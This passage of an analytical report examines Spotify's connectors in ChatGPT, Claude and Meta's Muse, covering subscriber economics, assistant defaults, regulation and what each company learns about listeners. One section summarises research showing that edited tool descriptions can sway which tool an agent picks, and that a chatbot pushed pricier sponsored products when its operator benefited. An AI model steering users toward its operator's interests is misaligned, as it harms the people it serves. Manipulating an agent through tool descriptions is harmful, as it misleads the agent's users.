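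Spotify launched in ChatGPT on 6 October 2025 and gained more users that quarter than in any before it, but the growth may have had other causes. In the call transcribed by Complete Music Update, Norström credited Wrapped, the annual summary of each person's listening, which more than 300 million people used. Wrapped's first day also brought in more subscribers than any other day in Spotify's history. The company had also improved its free service shortly before the quarter began.

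The figures for the third quarter of 2026 could mislead in the opposite direction, by making assistants seem to bring Spotify few listeners. Spotify launched on Muse in September, yet gained only 11 million users in the quarter. Norström had warned of slow user growth on the second-quarter call. Spotify was deliberately making its free service less convenient in some emerging markets, partly by changing how many ads people heard, in the hope that more of them would pay.

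A more basic problem is that the totals don't show how assistants affect existing subscribers. A subscriber who starts asking Claude for playlists was already a monthly active user, so the count stays the same however often they do it, even if Claude is the only reason they haven't cancelled.

Spotify could measure a connector's effect by comparing similar people with and without access to it. The ChatGPT launch allowed a rough version of this test, because it covered 145 countries in October but did not reach the UK and the EU until December. If the integration made people listen more or cancel less, the change should have appeared earlier in the first group of countries. Spotify has not published this comparison.

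### What listening through an assistant earns

Spotify earns more from extra listening by subscribers only if they stay longer or choose a more expensive plan, but it earns money from free listeners whenever they hear or see ads. In ChatGPT, tapping a track opens Spotify's app, where ads can play as usual. Hall reports in *Claude just gained Spotify music and podcast integration* that people can play audio in Claude without leaving the chat. Spotify has not said whether free listeners hear ads there. Even if they do, they would not see the ads that appear on screen in Spotify's app.

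In the third quarter, Spotify made about €5.06 of gross profit per subscriber and about €0.18 per free listener. At those rates, one new subscriber is worth about as much as 28 new free listeners. If assistants brought Spotify a million free listeners who never subscribed, it would gain about as much gross profit as it would from 36,000 new subscribers.

Spotify's best hope is that some of the free listeners will upgrade. The connectors give them a reason to, because ChatGPT and Claude offer playlists made from detailed requests only to Premium users. The share of users who pay has room to grow. In Sweden, Spotify's oldest market, half of users pay, according to Cobb, compared with about 39% worldwide. But Sweden is a rich country and took nearly two decades to reach that level, so it is an optimistic guide to what assistants could achieve elsewhere.

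### Which music services the assistants support

Google, Apple and Amazon each own an assistant and a music service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta own assistants but do not sell a rival music subscription, so they have less reason to steer people away from Spotify.

| Assistant | Main music services | Service used if the user names none |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Spotify and Apple Music | No fixed default announced; ChatGPT can suggest an app |
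| Claude | Spotify | No fixed default announced |
| Muse | Spotify | No default announced, but no major rival at the September launch |
| Gemini | YouTube Music, Spotify, Pandora and iHeartRadio | YouTube Music on Google's speakers, unless the user picks another |
| Alexa | Amazon Music, Spotify, Apple Music and others | Amazon Music, unless the user picks another |
| Siri | Apple Music, Spotify and others on the iPhone | Siri asks, or follows what the user usually plays; Apple Music on HomePod speakers, unless the user picks another supported service |

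Spotify's position in Claude and Muse looks strong, but it may not last. Anthropic's April announcement of consumer connectors, quoted by SQ Magazine, named Spotify and Audible but no rival music service. However, nothing suggests that Anthropic or Meta has promised Spotify exclusivity.

Spotify's app arrived in ChatGPT about ten weeks before Apple Music's. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Music Integration Is Now Live* (2025) describes an app that finds music, makes playlists and plays preview clips, even for people who don't subscribe to Apple Music. Subscribers can also add what they find to their libraries. The app cannot read their listening history, so ChatGPT chooses songs based on the conversation and its general knowledge. It doesn't play full tracks either, according to TechRadar's *I tried the Apple Music app for ChatGPT*.

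Spotify's version should therefore give better results to someone with a long listening history, but Apple's can be useful without one. AppleInsider's *How to use ChatGPT with Apple Music when search comes up short* found that ChatGPT handled vague requests well, such as one for alternative rock without the heavier grunge. When the assistant chooses the music, the music service only supplies the recordings, which is the role Spotify wants to avoid.

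Apple's decision to join ChatGPT also weakens Söderström's claim that Spotify is "unusually" well positioned, because being available everywhere no longer sets Spotify apart from its largest rivals. Apple has its own assistant, phones and, since iOS 26.4, a tool for making playlists from a written request, but it still wanted its music service to be available in another company's assistant.

### How ChatGPT picks an app

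OpenAI has published more than most assistant owners about how its assistant chooses apps. According to its developer guide, *User Interaction*, an app appears automatically when the user's prompt begins with the app's name. Spotify's launch publicity showed people how to do this. One sample prompt, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify brings music recommendations to ChatGPT via new integration*, begins "Spotify, I need something to keep me in the zone".

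If the user doesn't start by naming an app, ChatGPT may suggest one based on past use and the descriptions that developers write for their tools. Past use favours Spotify among people who have already linked their accounts. The runner in the earlier example has asked ChatGPT for Spotify playlists before, so a plain request for running music would probably bring up Spotify again.

ChatGPT has no such history for a person who has never linked a music service, so OpenAI's other rules matter more. OpenAI tells developers that useful apps with satisfied users may get better placement in the directory or "proactive suggestions". Spotify has a good chance of meeting that standard, but so does Apple Music. OpenAI decides which apps qualify and can change the rules.

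An assistant's owner could also charge music services to be the default. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. If OpenAI or Meta auctioned the default place for music, Spotify would be bidding against three of the richest companies in the world. Spotify's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was €672 million. None of the assistant owners has announced such an auction, and many users would be annoyed if an assistant ignored their existing subscriptions to favor an advertiser.

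### What happened with smart speakers

Smart speakers put Spotify in a similar position a decade ago. Amazon released the Echo in 2014, and by default it played requests on Amazon's own music service. Spotify arrived on the Echo in early 2016. Owners could make it the default in the Alexa app, but those who didn't had to add "on Spotify" to each request.

Amazon also competed on price. In October 2016 it introduced a $3.99-a-month music subscription that worked on a single Echo, when streaming usually cost $9.99 a month. In April 2019 it added free music with ads, about seven months before Spotify's free service reached Echo speakers in the United States.

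When Google launched its Home speaker in 2016, it let people choose a default music service from several, including Spotify. Apple was the most restrictive, and when the HomePod launched in 2018, it accepted voice requests only for Apple Music. To play other services on it, people had to send the audio from another device. Apple announced in 2020 that it would open the speaker to other music services.

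Amazon, Google and Apple have not published how many speaker owners changed the default music service, but an experiment with search engines gives some idea of how people behave. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, changed some people's default from Google to Bing, and many of them didn't change it back. Among Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep it. Some of the attachment to a familiar service is therefore habit, which people can lose after using a rival for a while.

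A Spotify subscriber who leaves an assistant's default on Amazon Music is wasting money they have already spent, so they have a good reason to take a minute to change the setting. People don't have that reason to change a default search engine. Someone with no music subscription doesn't have it either, and will probably accept whatever plays.

The default music services on smart speakers did not stop Spotify's growth. Spotify had about 30 million subscribers in March 2016, shortly after it became available on the Echo, and has about ten times as many now. But most people chose a music service on their phone and then connected it to the speaker. If people start going to an assistant first to find music, its default will matter more than a speaker's did.

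Regulators acted slowly. The European Commission opened an inquiry into smart devices and voice assistants in 2020, and its final report in 2022 recorded complaints about defaults and assistants that favoured their makers' services. The EU's Digital Markets Act, passed the same year, requires the largest platforms to let people easily change virtual assistant defaults that steer them to the platform's own services. That duty covers only services the Commission has designated, and its first list, in September 2023, included no virtual assistants.

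Britain's Media Act 2024 requires major voice assistants to play a licensed British radio station when someone asks for it, and forbids them to charge the station for this. The Act gives music services no equivalent right.

In 2025, the US court that found Google had illegally protected its search monopoly barred the company from making exclusive distribution deals, including for its assistant, Gemini. Google may still pay for its products to be the default. The ruling does not control which music service Gemini uses.

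### How AI agents choose between similar options

An AI agent can weigh the options each time instead of following a fixed setting, as a speaker does. Researchers have begun to measure what influences the agent's choices.

A connector presents Spotify to the model as a set of tools with written descriptions, so the experiments closest to music are those on how models choose tools. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models choose between tools that did the same job, then edited the description of one. Some edits only added a sentence saying that the tool was the most effective and should be called whenever possible. With the right edits, GPT-4.1 used a tool more than ten times as often as one whose description was unchanged.

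*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on equivalent tools from competing providers. Some models kept choosing the same provider, while others favoured whichever tool was listed first. A model also became more biased towards a tool after training on data that mentioned it repeatedly. This could help Spotify, which people write about often, although the study did not test music brands.

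Position also matters in shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the positions, prices and labels of products in a mock online shop. Every model was more likely to buy products in the top row, but the best column differed between models. The models were less likely to buy a product marked as sponsored and more likely to buy one that the shop endorsed.

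Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had customers' agents deal with businesses' agents in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built at Microsoft. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did.

Assistants' bias against sponsored products seems to disappear when their own operator benefits. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in situations where the operator's interests conflicted with the user's. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Together with the mock shop results, this suggests that a music service would gain little from a "sponsored" label but could gain a lot from an agreement with the assistant's operator.

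These results apply only partly to music. A shopping agent can choose a different seller for every order, but a music assistant usually has one linked account and can't play full songs on demand from a service the user doesn't pay for. If the runner has linked only Spotify, the order of a list can't affect which service the assistant uses. The biases would matter when someone links a music service for the first time or has linked two.

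Price also matters less, since the main services cost about the same. A model has few other grounds for choosing one large catalogue over another, so position and wording have more influence. The models in the 2025 experiments are well behind today's, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. But a better model would still follow its owner's instructions about which service to suggest.

### How many subscribers Spotify could lose

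Suppose 10% of Spotify's 306 million subscribers begin most of their listening in an outside assistant, and 5% of those people switch to a rival within a year because the assistant steers them there. Spotify would lose about 1.5 million subscribers (306 million × 0.10 × 0.05).

Spotify expects to gain about 10 million subscribers in the fourth quarter of 2026, so the loss would equal about two weeks of growth at that pace. At €1.70 of gross profit per subscriber per month, the loss would reduce Spotify's gross profit by around €31 million a year, or about 0.5%.

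Both percentages are guesses, and the answer changes a great deal with them.

| Subscribers who mainly start in an assistant | 1% of them switch | 5% switch | 20% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 million | 1.5 million | 6.1 million |
| 25% | 0.8 million | 3.8 million | 15.3 million |
| 50% | 1.5 million | 7.7 million | 30.6 million |

Spotify has added more than 25 million subscribers in each of the past five years, according to AllMind AI. Only the losses in the bottom right-hand corner of the table would offset a year of that growth. Losses that large would require both a big change in how people start their music and an assistant that pushes them strongly towards a rival, perhaps by offering to move their playlists and cancel their Spotify subscription.

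Even the smaller losses are large compared with one of the gains Spotify hopes for. In an earlier example, the convenience of assistants cut monthly cancellations from 2% to 1.9%. That would keep about 370,000 of the 30.6 million subscribers in the first row from leaving over a year. Spotify would lose four times as many if 5% switched to a rival. The loss would equal the gain if about 1.2% switched, so agents could hurt Spotify on this measure even if very few people did.

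The calculation leaves out subscribers whom assistants could bring to Spotify from Apple Music or Amazon Music. But Spotify is the largest service, so it would lose the most subscribers if assistants made people equally likely to leave any service.

New subscribers may be a bigger concern than existing ones. At the assumed cancellation rate of 2% a month, Spotify loses about 18 million subscribers a quarter, so it has to sign up about 28 million to grow by 10 million. If a tenth of those looked for a music service through an assistant, and half of that tenth ended up with a rival, Spotify would miss out on about 1.4 million sign-ups a quarter. That is nearly as many as it would lose to switching in a year in the first example. The assistant's default would also have the most influence over these people, because they have no linked account or past use for the assistant to follow.

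## What Spotify and the assistant each learn about the listener

Even if an assistant keeps sending the runner to Spotify, the assistant's owner could eventually learn enough from the exchange to choose the music itself. Söderström told investors that Spotify had guarded against this. According to EconoTimes, he said partner agents do not receive Spotify's listener data. He also said, in a remark Yildirim quotes, that Spotify learns from the agents' requests "things that we wouldn't have known otherwise about your interests", and he called the result a positive data loop.

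### One request for a running playlist

Suppose the runner has spent half an hour working on a training plan with ChatGPT. They have mentioned their age, a sore knee and their usual run at seven on Tuesdays. Then they ask it for an hour of running music from Spotify.

| Step | What ChatGPT knows | What Spotify knows |
|---|---|---|
| The runner asks for music | The whole conversation, plus any memories of earlier ones | Nothing about this run |
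| ChatGPT sends the request | Nothing new | What the request contains, and whose account it concerns |
| Spotify chooses the songs | Nothing new | How the request fits with years of taste data |
| The playlist comes back | The names of about 16 tracks and their artists | What it recommended |
| The runner listens in Spotify's app | Only what the runner mentions later | Every play and skip |

The request can contain more than a description of the music. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may send an app relevant parts of the conversation and, if the user has turned on Memory, relevant memories. The app may also receive the user's IP address, device details, time zone and approximate location, sometimes down to a postal code. These terms cover all apps, but OpenAI says not every app receives the same information. Spotify could learn about the sore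 knee if ChatGPT treated it as relevant, perhaps because the runner needs a slower pace.

### When the data loop is positive

How much Spotify gains depends on what the runner would have done without ChatGPT. If they would have played an old running playlist, Spotify now also learns the length and pace of the run. If they would have used another music service, Spotify gains the request and all the listening that follows.

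But if the runner would otherwise have asked Talk to Spotify, the assistant in Spotify's own app, Spotify may learn less. It would have had the runner's exact words and any follow-up questions, but now it gets only what ChatGPT passes on. It also loses what people reveal by browsing, such as the albums they look at but don't play. As more people use Spotify's own conversational features, requests from outside assistants will be more likely to replace equally informative requests made in Spotify's app.

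The loop also depends on partners continuing to send useful detail. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to apps in 2025, it told developers to collect only the data their tools needed and not to try to reconstruct the whole conversation. OpenAI could shorten the runner's request to "fast songs, one hour" and still get a decent playlist, but Spotify would learn little about the runner.

Spotify's *Privacy Policy* (US version, effective July 2026) covers prompts to AI features and people's use of outside apps with Spotify. Spotify may use this information to improve recommendations, train its models and tailor ads. The policy gives a narrower reason for collecting data from connected apps, to make the integration possible, but the data loop relies on the broader uses.

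After 90 days, Spotify deletes personal data that people enter in searches, but it keeps their streaming history for as long as the account exists. Its policy does not specify which rule applies to a request from ChatGPT. Even if Spotify deletes the wording of the request after 90 days, it will still have a record of the songs the runner played. It may also keep what it has inferred about their interests.

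### What the assistant can infer from a playlist

ChatGPT can learn about the runner's taste from the playlist without seeing Spotify's records, because Spotify used those records to make it. Suppose one listener in ten is a fan of a certain band, and Spotify includes the band in 60% of fans' running playlists but only 5% of other people's. Among 1,000 listeners, 60 of the 100 fans and 45 of the 900 others would get a playlist that includes the band. So if the band appears in the runner's playlist, the chance that the runner is a fan rises from 10% to 57% (60/105).

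If the band appears in a second playlist, the chance rises to 94%, assuming the two playlists are independent. They won't be entirely independent, because a recommender that guesses wrongly once may repeat the mistake. Famous running songs reveal much less. If Spotify gave a well-known track to 60% of its fans and 40% of everyone else, seeing it would raise the chance from 10% to only 14%.

A single playlist might still be enough for a rough profile, since 15 tracks were enough in the Deezer study. But people in that study had played those tracks, while Spotify's playlist may include songs the runner has never heard and won't like.

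Some requests reveal a listener's history more directly. VICE magazine suggested asking ChatGPT for a playlist of your most-played songs in a genre. If Spotify answers accurately, ChatGPT receives part of that history as a list of songs.

This may explain why Forristal, unlike Söderström, described the link as sharing listening history. TechRadar's *I tried the Spotify app for ChatGPT* also describes ChatGPT as now able to understand the reviewer's taste and history. But users cannot tell from a well-chosen playlist whether ChatGPT read their history or only received Spotify's selection. The connector may also have changed in the year between those articles and Söderström's remark.

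Repeated requests reveal a listener's habits as well as taste. Someone who regularly asks for lullabies at three in the morning, for example, probably has a baby. The assistant would learn this whichever music service played the songs, so Spotify cannot prevent it by protecting its listening data.

### Two different promises

When Spotify launched on Claude, it said it "does not share any music, podcasts, or other audio or video content" with Anthropic for training. This promise is separate from Söderström's, though the two are easy to confuse. Music Business Worldwide reported that Spotify had earlier made the same promise about OpenAI.

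That promise protects artists, podcasters and record labels, who don't want AI companies to train models on their work without permission. PPC Land points out that it does not cover data about listeners' behaviour or preferences. Spotify could keep the promise and still give Anthropic someone's entire listening history. VICE seems to have confused creators' content with listeners' data, since it took the promise to mean that users would not have to opt out of sharing their own data.

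Söderström made his promise about listeners' data to investors, for whom the data is a business asset. The promise does not appear in the Claude announcement. His legal duty not to mislead investors makes the promise somewhat more credible, but a clear commitment in the privacy policy would protect listeners better.

### What the written terms allow

The policy allows Spotify to share more than Söderström described. Spotify may give an outside app account details and usage data. Usage data includes streaming history, searches, playlists and Spotify's inferences about the user's age and interests. Spotify may share this only if the user has chosen to connect the app and the integration needs the data, or if the user otherwise gives permission.

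The same terms cover speakers, televisions and cars, so they aren't evidence that any assistant receives all of this. But they would allow Spotify to share listening histories with a future assistant without changing its policy, if the integration needed that data.

The permissions on the sign-in page are a better guide to what a particular connector can do. Spotify's standard permissions separate recently played tracks, most-played artists, saved music and current playback, so an app can have access to one without the others. Anthropic's *Spotify*, the connector's page in Claude's directory, lists six tools: creating playlists, searching, fetching tracks, adding items to the library, removing them and getting what is currently playing.

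None of the tools is labelled as retrieving past listening, which fits Söderström's account, although the page doesn't explain which tracks Claude can fetch. The tool for current playback does give Claude a little listener data. An assistant that used it every few minutes could build its own listening history, though there is no evidence that Claude does this. Anthropic also warns that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot guarantee that they won't change.

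Each assistant's owner has its own rules for what happens to a playlist once it appears in a chat.

| | Storage | Training | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Memory can save details from connected apps, with some exceptions | Personal users can opt out; some app data is excluded | OpenAI began testing ads in the US in early 2026 and said advertisers would not see conversations |
| Claude | Anthropic keeps chats for longer if the user allows training | Under terms introduced in 2025, personal users choose whether to allow it | Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads |
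| Muse | Remembers preferences between sessions | Users can opt out | Meta says there are no ads in Muse and that it keeps conversations out of its ad systems |

Whether AI companies train on its playlists matters to Spotify, because a request and the playlist that answers it make a useful training example for a recommender. At 16 tracks per playlist, about 62,500 requests would produce a million pairs of requests and tracks, roughly the number that Spotify's researchers used to train Text2Tracks. An AI company could use such pairs to imitate some of Spotify's choices without seeing anyone's listening history. OpenAI excludes some app data from training, but it is unclear from its general terms whether that includes Spotify's playlists. Spotify has good reason to forbid such training in its contracts with partners, and may already do so.

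### Privacy and security in Muse

Muse, Meta's agent, can learn more about a person than most assistants because it can connect to so many other services. Keverenge lists connectors to email, calendars, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, and Plaid, which links apps to people's bank accounts. If someone connects them all, Muse can combine their music with their spending, exercise and restaurant bookings, so Spotify supplies only a small part of what it learns.

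Yildirim raises two concerns about this kind of integration. The companies behind agents reportedly keep very detailed files on their users, and Gizmodo has also reported that Muse collects information about other people in a user's life, who may never have agreed to it. For example, a calendar entry for a road trip can reveal who else is in the car.

The other concern is security. Gizmodo reported that Meta had patched a major "zero-day" vulnerability in Muse, a flaw that attackers could have exploited before a fix existed. An agent with access to many accounts is an attractive target because one weakness could expose several services. An intruder could do much more harm with access to someone's email or payments than with access to their playlists.

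Meta has described several protections for users of Muse, its personal AI agent. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each user has a separate virtual machine for their agent and data, so one person's agent cannot reach another's. A separate system called Sentinel controls Muse's access to the internet. It distinguishes permission to read from permission to make changes, sets time limits and stops Muse to ask the user before anything consequential. Muse also keeps a record of its actions. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Meta encrypts the connection between the virtual machine and the user's device.

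These measures mainly protect users from outsiders and from the agent's mistakes, and do less to limit what Meta can learn. Meta planned to release a confidential version later in 2026 that would prevent even Meta from seeing a user's data. Until then, as Constantin points out, its promise about advertising is a policy that no technical limit enforces. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, so it has an unusually strong incentive to change that policy.

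### What the listener can undo

A listener can disconnect Spotify from an assistant at any time. Spotify lists many connected services under "Apps" in the user's account, and ChatGPT has its own setting for removing an app. OpenAI notes that changing an app's permissions does not disconnect it.

Disconnecting Spotify stops future access but does not erase what the assistant already has. In ChatGPT, old chats and memories remain until the user deletes them separately. If the runner disconnects Spotify but keeps the chat with the playlist, ChatGPT may still be able to use those 16 songs to infer the runner's taste. Turning off Memory does not disconnect Spotify.

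Users delete data from Spotify separately. They can remove playlists and saved songs themselves, ask Spotify to delete other data, or close the account. Spotify reports that it received 8.3 million deletion requests worldwide in 2025 and took 15 days on average to respond. It also received about 1.5 million requests for a copy of the user's data. If each came from a different person or household, they represent a tiny fraction of Spotify's users.

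In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see their data, correct it and, in many cases, have it deleted. A company normally has one month to respond to a request. It must have a legal basis for using the data, collect no more than it needs, and explain what it will use the data for. If it relies on consent, withdrawing that consent must be as easy as giving it. Health information has extra protection, so ChatGPT and Spotify would need a stronger justification for sharing information about the listener's sore knee than for sharing the tempo.

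Spotify's *GDPR Article 15 Information* explains why the company uses people's data and what kinds of recipients it may share the data with. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that people can normally find out exactly who received their data. A listener in France could ask Spotify whether it had sent any of their data to OpenAI, and what it had sent. The answer would test Söderström's promise more directly than anything Spotify has published.

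Listeners can have trouble using their rights to see and delete their data. In 2023, Sweden's data protection authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million, for not explaining clearly enough how it used the data it gave people on request. The right to deletion has exceptions, and a listener who wants an exchange completely deleted has to ask both Spotify and the assistant's provider.

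### Which company learns more

When a long-standing Spotify subscriber asks ChatGPT for a running playlist, OpenAI probably learns more than Spotify does from the first few requests. Spotify already knows the subscriber's taste, so it learns only the details of one run, which OpenAI already has. OpenAI gets its first good evidence of that taste. Spotify still knows far more about the subscriber's music overall, and OpenAI learns less from each playlist that resembles the last.

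Spotify gains more from someone new to the service, because a detailed first request and an hour of plays and skips give it useful early information about their taste. If that person has used ChatGPT for years, ChatGPT may already have a record of which bands they like.

Where people listen also affects what each company learns. When the runner taps a track in ChatGPT and listens in Spotify's app, only Spotify sees which songs they skip. When they tell Muse to play something else, Meta's agent gets that feedback too, and can use it to make better requests and eventually, perhaps, to choose songs itself. So the data loop favours Spotify most in the ChatGPT design, where the assistant has the least control over playback, and least in Muse.
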